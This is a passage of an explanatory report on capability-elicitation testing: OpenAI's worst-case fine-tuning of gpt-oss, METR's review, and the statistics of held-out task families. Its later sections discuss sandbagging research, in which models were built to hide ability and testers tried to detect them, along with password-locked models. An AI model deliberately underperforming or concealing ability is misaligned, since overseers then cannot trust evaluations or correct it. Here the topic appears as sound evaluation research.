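OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight (freely downloadable) models, show how one developer handled many of these choices. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model before release, separately for cybersecurity and biology, to see how capable an attacker could make it. The assumed attacker has machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. In Redwood's terms, this is human-bounding elicitation, with OpenAI's researchers standing in for the attacker.

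### Which challenges went where

The security arm used capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions. Contestants find a flaw in a program or system and use it to recover a hidden string, the flag. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an in-house expert judged whether each challenge required high-school, collegiate or professional skill. The challenges also included an uncategorised set.

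| Tasks | Use | Main difference from the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 264 high-school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges | Training | None |
| Cybench, without a few challenges that overlapped with OpenAI's other sets | Deciding when to stop training | A separate collection |
| Professional challenges | Final test | Harder |
| Five simulated networks | Final test | Longer, with many linked steps |

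The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning in a container with a command line, security tools and a web browser. To stop it from looking up solutions, they had o3, an earlier OpenAI model, list the sites that carried write-ups or source code for each challenge. They repeated the search a few times and blocked every site on the list, along with any page that contained a flag or a challenge's name. They saw no cheating through the browser. They used Cybench as the development set.

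### A small gain and a score of zero

The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. According to the OpenAI card, the fine-tuned model was 3 percentage points behind o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. On the simulated networks, neither version succeeded without hints.

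The professional score is the chance that at least one of 12 attempts at a challenge succeeds, estimated from 16 attempts. Wallace and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the attempts at each challenge, so the intervals reflect chance variation between attempts but not the choice of challenges. A different set of professional challenges could have given a larger or smaller gain. The researchers also call these 95 percent intervals but describe taking the 5th and 95th percentiles, which span only 90 percent.

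None of the other methods they tried added more than four points. In one, they fine-tuned the model on successful solutions by a precursor of o3. In another, the model proposed several actions at each step and picked the best, much as METR's most elaborate agent did in 2024. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 percent on the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but probably not for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

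Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused the security tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. The browser also made little difference, because the trained model did not try to use it 74 percent of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time. Most failures came from poor general agent skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or guessing an answer too early. Gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent, so they were not surprised that practice on security challenges added little.

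This explanation fits the results, but it doesn't show that the model had reached its limit. Giving up early is close to what METR's 2024 guidelines call a spurious failure, and the earlier training had evidently not removed it. The 264 challenges may have been too few, or they may have done little to encourage better time management. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was fairly small and only partly covered the necessary skills.

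The effect of fine-tuning also varies with the learning rate, the number of steps and especially the data, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Nobody yet knows which combinations a thorough test has to include. OpenAI's team checked its settings with other researchers in the company, which makes a simple mistake less likely. Even so, the result shows only what a few training recipes achieved, and a better one might achieve more.

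### What the split by difficulty can support

The professional challenges test whether practice on easier problems helps with harder ones, but they are less clearly separate from the training challenges in other ways. The expert rated challenges individually, so some challenges from a competition could have gone into training and others into the final test. Cybench was a separate collection, but the overlaps the researchers removed show that it drew on some of the same competitions as OpenAI's other sets.

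The subject categories probably overlap even more. Training covered cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form), attacks on compiled programs and attacks on web applications, and OpenAI lists all four among the categories of its test challenges. A professional cryptography challenge might therefore rely on a harder version of a weakness that the model had practised on in a collegiate challenge. Under the rule given earlier, the two challenges would then belong to the same family, whatever their difficulty labels.

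| Possible claim | Support from the experiment |
|---|---|
| Practice on easier challenges added little on harder ones | Good, for this model and this amount of training |
| A well-resourced attacker could not raise the professional score much | Partial, because an attacker could also train on professional challenges |
| Security practice does not transfer to new kinds of security work | Little, because the only clearly different tasks were too hard |
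| Fine-tuning adds little to autonomy in general | Very little, because OpenAI trained only on security and biology |

As the second row shows, holding tasks out can conflict with estimating the worst case. The professional challenges were probably the most useful to train on, but OpenAI had to hold them out to keep the final test meaningful. An evaluator with more time could run the test as OpenAI did to measure how far the training carries over, then train a second copy on everything and score it on newly written challenges. The second copy would be closer to what an attacker would build.

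Splitting by category would have tested a broader claim. If OpenAI had kept every cryptography challenge out of training, a gain on professional cryptography challenges would have suggested that the model had learned something more general, such as how to handle its tools better. But cryptography was one of the best-covered subjects in the training data, so leaving it out would have removed a lot of practice. It would also have made the trained model a poorer stand-in for one an attacker would train, since an attacker has no reason to skip a category.

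The most informative design would compare two copies of the model on professional cryptography challenges, one trained on all categories and one trained without cryptography. The gain would depend on cryptography practice if only the first copy improved, but not if both improved equally. With a total gain as small as OpenAI's, the comparison would probably have been inconclusive, so it makes sense to check for a clear gain on the development tasks before starting a second run.

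### Why a zero says little about transfer

The simulated networks are the closest the experiment comes to a held-out task family. The agent has to work towards a goal through a chain of steps, sometimes across several machines, instead of recovering one flag. This makes the networks more relevant to autonomy than the professional challenges.

But both versions of the model scored zero, so the scores don't show whether the model learned nothing or improved but still couldn't finish. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each test, which could also miss a small improvement. If fine-tuning had raised the chance of success on one network from zero to 2 percent per attempt, all 30 attempts would still have failed about 55 percent of the time. Yet an attacker allowed 12 attempts would succeed about one time in five.

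OpenAI also tested the models on the networks with a rough plan as a hint, and with part of the solution code. Easier versions like these can detect changes that the full task can't, but the two accounts of the results differ. Wallace and colleagues report that the models scored zero on the networks unless they had hints, while the model card reports no success even with hints. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference. An evaluator could instead award partial credit for each stage that the agent completes. An even simpler option is to include some tasks that the original model occasionally solves, so that the score can rise or fall.

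The score of zero also goes out of date quickly as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The same five networks might now be too easy to show a gain from fine-tuning.

### The biology arm trained closer to the test

In biology, OpenAI wrote training data to resemble ProtocolQA, a test that gives the model a published laboratory procedure with an error in it, describes the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. In its review of OpenAI's method, METR (2025) explains that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's three other biology evaluations but not on ProtocolQA, so a model's score on this test could decide whether OpenAI classed the model as High.

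METR asked OpenAI to fine-tune on data more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI added a synthetic dataset in which o3 inserted errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. Some of the other training data came from LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA. After this training, gpt-oss still did worse than the human experts at debugging protocols.

The synthetic set and ProtocolQA are one family under the family rule, because the main step in both is finding a planted error. Any improvement would therefore be a held-in gain. Some published protocols may also appear in both sets.

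This is arguably elicitation. A model may know the relevant biology but have little practice checking a procedure line by line, and training would bring that knowledge out. An attacker with access to a model as good as o3 could also build the same training set, so the training is legitimate in a worst-case test.

It is arguably teaching the test, because ProtocolQA is only a proxy. OpenAI uses it to judge whether a model could help someone whose experiment has failed for unknown reasons. A model could learn to spot planted errors by their typical signs, such as an implausible temperature or a missing step. Its score would then rise without the model becoming much more useful in a laboratory.

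The disagreement mattered less because gpt-oss didn't reach the experts' level. If a model still falls short of experts after extra practice on near copies of the test, that practice can't be the reason it looks safe. Had gpt-oss reached that level, OpenAI would have had to find out whether the new score reflected ability outside ProtocolQA. An evaluator can therefore accept training tasks closer to the test when the result is likely to be "still below the threshold", but needs properly held-out families to claim that a model has gained a general ability.

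OpenAI had a second test that could have helped, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then added errors and described the results. This makes copying from the web much less likely, although the solution method is still the same. Both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did significantly better on this test than the other open-weight models. The original already had that lead, so the extra training can't explain it. Every model OpenAI reports on, including o3, scored below the experts' 80th percentile of 36.4 percent.

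### METR's 17 recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Seven of the 17 concerned elicitation, six further evaluations and one mitigation, and three were requests for information. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, whereas METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may come from the urgent request for clear criteria for rating a model as High, which METR considers only partially addressed. METR counts the other five urgent recommendations as implemented.

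OpenAI told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much higher a score would have had to be to change the verdict.

METR reviewed the method but did not test the model. It worked from a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, which would leave little time to write new task families. None of METR's six urgent recommendations concerned how OpenAI had divided the security challenges. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft.

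OpenAI also consulted SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and it acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations. METR wanted more training data like ProtocolQA, but another reviewer wanted OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA for its thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that none of its other tests gave the same signal.

### Why OpenAI left out self-improvement

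OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the tracked category closest to autonomy. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model was not close to the High threshold and that they thought it "unlikely that incremental fine-tuning would substantially increase these agentic capabilities". They add that gpt-oss had already been trained on many software and research tasks, so it probably had little hidden ability left to bring out.

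The first reason was sound at the time. For self-improvement, High means that the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, and gpt-oss was well short of that. But a reason like this can soon stop being true. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates the GPT-5.6 models High in biology and cybersecurity but not in self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra was still below the self-improvement threshold in September, and its successor reached it in November.

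Open-weight models are moving in the same direction. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* describes a model released in December 2026 for long software and agent tasks, under a licence that allows fine-tuning. In Amazon's own comparison on a software-engineering test, Ergo scored below GPT-6 Astra, so it may also be below the threshold for self-improvement. But a closed model crossed that gap between September and November, so the gap is too small to justify skipping the test on future open-weight models.

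The second reason is a prediction that OpenAI did not test. The security arm partly supports it, since practice on agent tasks added little to a model that already had extensive agent training. However, OpenAI trained the model on security problems, while most of the model's remaining failures were in general agent skill. Training aimed at those failures might have helped more, and the benefit could have extended to research and engineering tasks.

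Earlier training also makes the missing experiment harder to run. If the developer has already trained the model on many kinds of software and research tasks, some of the evaluator's held-out families may not be new to it. To tell which ones are new, an outside evaluator would need at least a description of the task families the developer trained on.

### Later uses of the method

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported this kind of fine-tuning test before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

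At least one developer has since repeated part of the method. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests of the company's Inkling models, released in 2026. The company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them for cybersecurity risks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The results remained comparable to those of existing open-weight models. This corresponds to the simpler half of OpenAI's experiment, in which the model had no training on the tested skill. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, separately tested Inkling for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage.

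No developer or evaluator seems to have published a full repeat of the method for autonomy, and guidance for open-weight developers may not change that soon. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave loss of control out of the risks they identify in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing the weights makes it worse. That is a reason to give less attention to models that escape control unaided, but it doesn't cover a person who deliberately trains a downloaded model to work alone for days on something harmful. OpenAI had the same kind of attacker in mind for biology and cybersecurity.

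## How much a few held-out families can show

Suppose a fine-tuned model solves half of 40 tasks from four held-out families, and an evaluator uses that score to estimate how often the model would succeed on new families. If the 40 tasks were unrelated, the score would have a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of about 8 percentage points. Because tasks within a family are related, the standard error could easily be 17 points, and repeating each task many times would hardly reduce it. The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of held-out families than on the number of tasks or attempts.

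### Attempts, tasks and families

Luck affects the score at three levels. The model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Some tasks in a family are harder than others. And the model may be good at some families and bad at others, such as server repairs and cryptography. With equal-sized families, the three add up like this:

Standard error² = F/G + T/(G × m) + R/(G × m × k)

G is the number of families, m the number of tasks in each, and k the number of attempts at each task. F is the variance (a measure of spread) between families, T the variance between tasks in the same family, and R the variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task reduce only the last term, while more families reduce all three. The table uses invented but plausible values of 0.10 for F, 0.10 for T and 0.05 for R.

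| Families | Tasks per family | Attempts per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 17.0 points |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 16.6 points |
| 4 | 20 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 12.7 points |
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 12.0 points |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 7.9 points |

Attempting each task eight times instead of once takes 280 extra attempts and lowers the standard error by about a third of a point. Spreading the original 40 tasks over eight families lowers it by more than four points.

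*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows a similar limit for tasks rather than families, using simulated results for 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. With only 20 tasks, even unlimited attempts at each would have left the standard error at about 7.1 points.

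Real agents also tend to get the same result each time they attempt a task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. A system passed every attempt or failed every attempt at a task in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if task length were the only thing affecting its success and attempts were otherwise independent. A second attempt at a task therefore adds much less information than a first attempt at a new one.

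Repeated attempts are still worthwhile when families are very small. For a family of three tasks and the value of R above, random variation between attempts alone gives the measured gain a standard error of 18 points if each task is attempted once before and once after training. Eight attempts at each task, both before and after, reduce the standard error to about 6.5 points.

An evaluator who only wants to know how the model does on these four families can leave out F, and one who only cares about these 40 tasks can leave out T as well. OpenAI's intervals for gpt-oss cover only this second, narrower case, because the researchers resampled attempts but not challenges. An evaluator making a claim about new families has to include all three terms and assume that the held-out families resemble a random sample of the families that matter. That is rarely true of a suite that people wrote for convenience.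 Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### How many independent tasks a family is worth

The correlation between results on tasks in the same family, written ρ (rho), measures how much one result reveals about another. If ρ is 0, knowing the result on one task doesn't help predict the next once the model's overall success rate is known. If ρ is 1, the model solves either every task in a family or none of them. If ρ is 0.4 and the overall success rate is 50 percent, the model's chance of solving a task is 70 percent when it has solved another in the same family and 30 percent when it has failed one.

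With m tasks in each family, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent tasks by a factor called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For families of ten and a ρ of 0.4, this is 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6. Forty tasks therefore give about as much information as 40/4.6 ≈ 8.7 independent tasks. At a success rate of 50 percent, the standard error rises from √(0.25/40), or 8 percentage points, to √(0.25/8.7), or 17 points. The example values of F, T and R also give a ρ of 0.4, since F is 40 percent of their total.

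Published results for question-answering tests suggest that 0.4 is a reasonable guess, though it could be far off for a particular suite. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for related questions, on three tests taken by Anthropic models. The last column is a rough calculation from the paper's figures that assumes all groups in a test are the same size.

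| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions about shared passages | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM, the same sums in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H, questions about shared passages | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

Agent tasks that share code or a solution method could easily have a higher ρ than questions about the same passage. An evaluator can estimate ρ from the original model's scores on the training and development families before deciding how many families to hold out. The ρ for gains may differ, because a model can do poorly across a whole family and then improve on only some of its tasks.

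Unequal family sizes make the problem worse. The split suggested earlier for METR's 195 tasks put 61 in the final test, in families of 38, 17, 4 and 2. If ρ is 0.4 and every task is weighted equally, those 61 tasks count as only five independent ones, because the Fermi estimates dominate. Weighting each family equally raises the number to between seven and eight. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, uses a compromise and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. That would raise the number to about seven.

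### Comparing scores before and after training

Evaluators usually care more about the gain from fine-tuning than about the score itself. The gain is easier to measure in one respect, because both versions of the model attempt the same tasks. A hard family lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels in the difference.

METR (2026), which compared two evaluation platforms, shows how much it helps to compare results task by task. GPT-4o's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time, was 9.2 minutes on one platform and 6.0 on the other. Each figure fell well inside the other's 95 percent interval, but a task-by-task comparison found a statistically significant difference for GPT-4o, and another for o3. The published intervals were too wide for comparing the platforms because they also included uncertainty from the choice of families and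 tasks, which was the same on both.

Subtraction doesn't cancel differences between families in how much the model gains. Suppose a model gains 20, 15, 5 and −4 points on four held-out families of equal size. The average is 9. To find the interval, the evaluator squares each family's distance from the average (11, 6, −4 and −13) and adds the squares to get 342. Dividing by three, one less than the number of families, gives a variance of 114 and a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Dividing that by the square root of four, the number of families, gives a standard error of 5.3 points.

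With a large sample, a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. With only four families, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, so the multiplier comes from the t distribution and rises to 3.18 (three degrees of freedom). The interval then runs from −8 to 26 points, so the training may have done anything from slight harm to a great deal of good.

Methods designed for large samples can make the same four gains look much more conclusive.

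| Method | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| t distribution with three degrees of freedom | −8.0 to 26.0 |
| Clustered standard error with a multiplier of 1.96 | −0.1 to 18.1 |
| Resampling the four families | 0.5 to 17.5 |

The second row uses Miller's formula for paired, clustered scores, which doesn't correct for a small number of groups. This hardly matters for his examples, which all have at least 250 groups. But with four families whose gains follow a normal distribution, an interval from this formula would contain the true average only about 81 percent of the time. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, makes these calculations easy to run, so evaluators should check how many families they have. Economists often face the same problem, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to empirical practice, cites many methods for small numbers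 of groups.

The third row uses the bootstrap. A program draws four families at random, allowing repeats, and averages their gains. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages. METR's version draws families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) applies it to about 230 tasks in about 80 families, enough for the method to work reasonably well. Four families allow only 35 different combinations, and none of them can include a family worse than the worst one in the test. Resampling tasks and attempts as well would widen the interval somewhat, but every draw would still come from the same four families.

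Even METR's large suite gives intervals that often span a factor of two in each direction. When METR left out the tasks that were publicly available, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, which contributes five tasks. METR suspects that this mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter, and considers the choice of tasks a more important source of uncertainty than the statistical method.

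Measuring each family precisely doesn't solve the problem either. Milletarì and Kundu report results for a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning in five business scenarios, with about 100 tasks each. Each scenario has its own tools and starting state, so it is roughly a task family. The model gained 9.3 points in booking, 8.6 in car insurance, 8.8 in consulting, 3.9 in retail and 14.5 in banking, each with a standard error of about one point.

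The average gain was 9.0 points. For these five scenarios, the 95 percent interval is about 8.1 to 10.0. For new scenarios of the same general kind, the interval for the average gain is 4.4 to 13.7, about five times as wide, even with more than 500 tasks. Both intervals are calculated from the published figures. The second would be a held-out result only if the training had excluded all five scenarios.

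### Why a sign-flip test needs six families

The t distribution assumes that family gains roughly follow a bell curve, which four families are too few to check. A sign-flip test makes the weaker assumption that, if the training has no real effect, a family that gained 20 points could just as easily have lost 20. The evaluator lists every possible combination of plus and minus signs for the family gains and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed average.

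The gains in the four families, 20, 15, 5 and −4 points, add up to 36. Each could be positive or negative, which gives 2⁴, or 16, combinations of signs. Only two combinations total 36 or more, the observed one and the one in which the last family also gains 4 points. Reversing every sign in those two gives totals of −36 or less. The two-sided p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if training had no effect, is therefore 4/16, or 0.25.

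If all the families improve, only the real combination of signs and the one with every sign reversed are as extreme. The smallest possible p-value for G families is therefore 2/2^G, which is 0.25 for three families, 0.125 for four, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six. Getting below the usual limit of 0.05 takes at least six families. With exactly six, a loss in just one family, however small, raises the p-value above 0.05. With seven, the p-value can stay below 0.05 despite one small loss.

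An evaluator who decided in advance to test only for improvement could use a one-sided test, which needs five families. But fine-tuning can also lower scores on new families, as it did in several of the experiments above, so a two-sided test is usually better.

With few families, a t-test can give a much smaller p-value than the sign-flip test. Gains of 10, 11 and 12 points would give about 0.003 with a t-test and 0.25 with the sign-flip test. The difference comes entirely from the t-test's assumption that gains follow a bell curve across families. Three gains this close together are encouraging, but they may be close only because the suite's author wrote three similar families.

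### Rotating the held-out families

Rotating which families are held out can give a suite of 12 families 12 held-out gains instead of three or four. The table leaves out development families, which would come out of the training share.

| Design | Training runs | Training families in each run | Families with a held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split with three held out | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Rotation, three at a time | 4 | 9 | 12 |
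| Rotation, one at a time | 12 | 11 | 12 |

Leaving out three families at a time is usually better than leaving out one. The main drawback is that each run has two fewer families to train on, which may lower the gains slightly.

The 12 gains are not independent, because the runs share most of their training families. If the models happen to learn a useful habit from one training family, it can raise nearly all the gains. The gains will then look consistent partly because the runs had nearly the same training.

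Nobody can fully correct for this from a single rotation (usually called cross-validation in machine learning). *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no method of estimating the uncertainty of a rotation is unbiased for every kind of data. A 2003 conference version reports that simple estimates of this uncertainty may be far too small, and confirms it in numerical experiments.

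If the shared training gives every pair of the 12 family gains a correlation of only 0.1, the true standard error of the average is about 1.5 times the one an evaluator would calculate from the spread of the gains. An interval from a rotation is therefore best treated as a minimum for the uncertainty in the result.

The average gain from a rotation describes the training recipe (the data, method and settings), not any one model. If the evaluator then trains a final model on all 12 families, that model may well be better than any in the rotation, but there will be no held-out family left to test it on.

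Luck in training also affects a rotation differently from a fixed split. Luck alone put the best of Tu and Tu's three copies about 12 points ahead of the other two. In a fixed split, a lucky run raises the score on all the held-out families, so comparing the families can't reveal it. In a rotation, each family has its own run, so some of the luck shows up as differences between families and the interval includes it. An evaluator who uses a fixed split but wants to make a claim about the recipe should repeat the training at least two or three times.

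### The cost of choosing the best checkpoint

Suppose an evaluator tests ten checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on the held-out families and reports the best score. If all ten are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 5 points, that is an apparent gain of nearly 8 points with no real improvement.

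| Checkpoints compared | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard errors |
| 3 | 0.8 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors |
| 100 | 2.5 standard errors |

The bias is usually smaller in practice, because checkpoints from one run attempt the same tasks and so share much of their error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the bias is halved, to about 4 points in this example. The bias also shrinks if some checkpoints really are better, since part of the best score's lead then reflects a real difference.

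Choosing the checkpoint by its scores on the development families prevents this bias, because luck on the held-out families then can't affect the choice. This works only if the two sets of families aren't closely related. Otherwise, a checkpoint that scored well by luck on one set could also do so on the other.

With only two development families, the evaluator will often miss the best checkpoint. The fine-tuned model will then be somewhat weaker than it could be, which matters if the aim is to find an upper bound, but the reported score will still be a fair estimate for the chosen checkpoint.

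### What hierarchical models can and can't add

A hierarchical model estimates each family's result together with the spread between families. It pulls each family's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for families with little data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from UK AISI for this kind of analysis, partly because agent evaluations often have fewer than 20 data points.

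Suppose each family's gain in the earlier example has a standard error of 8 points from its tasks and attempts. The variance of the four gains was 114. About 64 of that would be noise, and the other 50 would be real differences between families. A simple hierarchical model would therefore keep 50/114, or 44 percent, of each family's distance from the average. The gain of 20 would become about 14, and the loss of 4 would become a gain of about 3. These corrections are sensible because the most extreme results in a small test are usually partly due to luck.

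However, the correction depends on how much gains vary between families, which is hard to estimate from only four. Even if family gains follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for their standard deviation runs from 6 to 40 points. Pooling helps when each group has little data, but when there are few groups, the result depends heavily on the prior, which is the evaluator's assumption about plausible values before seeing the data.

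The first worked example from Luettgau and colleagues, which estimates one model's score in two domains, coding and reasoning, shows how much a prior could matter. Their prior gave a 95 percent chance that the standard deviation between domains was below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or roughly 5 percentage points for scores near 50 percent. The actual scores were 47 and 84 percent. With 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, the data easily outweighed the prior within each domain.

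Forty tasks in four families might not outweigh a prior that favors small differences between families. The model would then treat the families as nearly alike and give an interval close to the one for 40 independent tasks, which is the mistake the model was supposed to prevent. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it. With a handful of families, the evaluator should also repeat the analysis with a much wider prior and report both intervals.

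*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that, on an agent benchmark, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning varied with the amount of data only a quarter as much as estimates made by resampling groups. This stability is useful, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, so it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

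These models are more convincing when there are many families. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data, which has 79 families, to fit separate effects for families, tasks and repeated attempts. They also checked their predictions on families left out of the fitting and calculated intervals with the family as the unit. Even so, most of the intervals for individual AI systems were too wide to show whether the new model predicted better than the old one. The improvement was clearer when they combined all 26 systems.

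### What 3, 6, 12 and 25 families can detect

The table below assumes that gains vary between families with a standard deviation of 10 points, close to the 10.7 in the worked example. This includes noise from tasks and attempts. The table also assumes unrelated families, roughly normal gains and a single final test. The second and third columns scale with the standard deviation, so both double if it is 20 points.

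The third column gives the true average gain that a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level would detect 80 percent of the time. An evaluator would need about 15 families to detect a gain of 8 points, the size of METR's improvement from better scaffolding in 2024. With twelve families from a rotation, the detectable gain would be somewhat larger than the table suggests, because the families' gains are not independent.

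If every held-out family improved, the last column gives the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the share of new families that would improve. With three held-out families, the training could still fail to help on most new ones even if all three improved.

| Held-out families | 95 percent interval around the average gain | Average gain detected 80 percent of the time | Smallest sign-flip p-value | Lowest plausible share of new families that improve |
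|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±25 points | 33 points | 0.25 | 37% |
| 6 | ±10 points | 14 points | 0.031 | 61% |
| 12 | ±6 points | 9 points | 0.0005 | 78% |
| 25 | ±4 points | 6 points | Below 0.0001 | 89% |

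## Control runs that separate hidden ability from new learning

A model might repair 30 percent of the servers in a held-out task family before fine-tuning and 50 percent afterwards. It may have been able to repair servers all along, and training may only have kept it from stopping after one failed command. It may have learned something new from the data-cleaning tasks it trained on, such as how to search system logs. Or a few training tasks may have been so similar to the held-out ones that it learned how to solve those particular tasks.

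A clean family split makes the last explanation unlikely, but it can't separate the other two, because a new skill can carry over to new families just as well as a corrected habit can. The held-out gain shows that the improvement is fairly general, but not whether the model had the ability before training.

Whether fine-tuning exposed a hidden ability or taught a new one hardly matters for a bound on what an attacker could achieve, but it does matter for a claim about the model as shipped. If the ability was hidden, a user might reach it with a better prompt, or the model might use it unprompted, and the developer's other tests have probably underestimated the model too. If fine-tuning taught the ability, people who can't fine-tune the model don't get it.

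Confusing hidden ability with new learning can also lead to false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by UK AISI, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and another team had to identify them. Even with permission to fine-tune, the testers judged only two of the five models correctly. They kept suspecting one harmless model because its score on a science test rose by 10 points after training on a single example.

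Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, offer a working definition of hidden ability. A model has a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator, for example, but can't include a French–English dictionary. The same idea applies to training data. One solved algebra problem can show a model how to lay out an answer, but it can't teach the model algebra. The more of the skill the data contains, the more training on it teaches the skill rather than eliciting it.

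When nobody has found the right prompt, control runs can provide indirect evidence of whether an ability was hidden or newly learned. The table shows the held-out result that each explanation predicts for three control runs.

| Control run | The ability was hidden | Training taught a new skill | Training taught the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training on a weaker model | The weaker model gains much less | The weaker model gains too, if it can learn the skill | The weaker model gains about as much |
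| Training on unrelated agent tasks | Most of the gain appears anyway | Little gain, unless the skill is general | No gain |
| Less training data | A few examples give most of the gain | The gain grows steadily with the data | The gain appears when the near copies enter the data |

A further control, on a model with a known hidden ability, checks whether the evaluator's training could have found such an ability at all.

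### The same training on a weaker or older model

The evaluator picks a reference model that can't do the held-out tasks even with good prompts. The evaluator then trains it on the same tasks, for the same number of steps and with the same scaffold as the model under test, and compares the two models' gains on the held-out tasks. Redwood's example of the 2024 date follows the same reasoning, since success after training is little evidence that a model already had the ability if even GPT-2 could learn the behaviour.

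The best evidence on how such comparisons turn out comes from "train before test", which gives every model the same training for a test before scoring it. The method is meant to compare models fairly when only some developers have prepared theirs for that kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) applied it to 56 base models, which have had little or no training as assistants. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

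With the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each test, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The remaining difference was small and not statistically significant. They also reproduced the lead by fine-tuning only some of the older models, and removed it by fine-tuning the rest.

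The older models gained far more from this training, and many that had been guessing improved by double digits. On MMLU, they seem to have lagged because they lacked practice with the format. When the researchers measured which full answer a model assigned the highest probability, instead of asking it to choose a letter, the newer models' lead disappeared without any fine-tuning.

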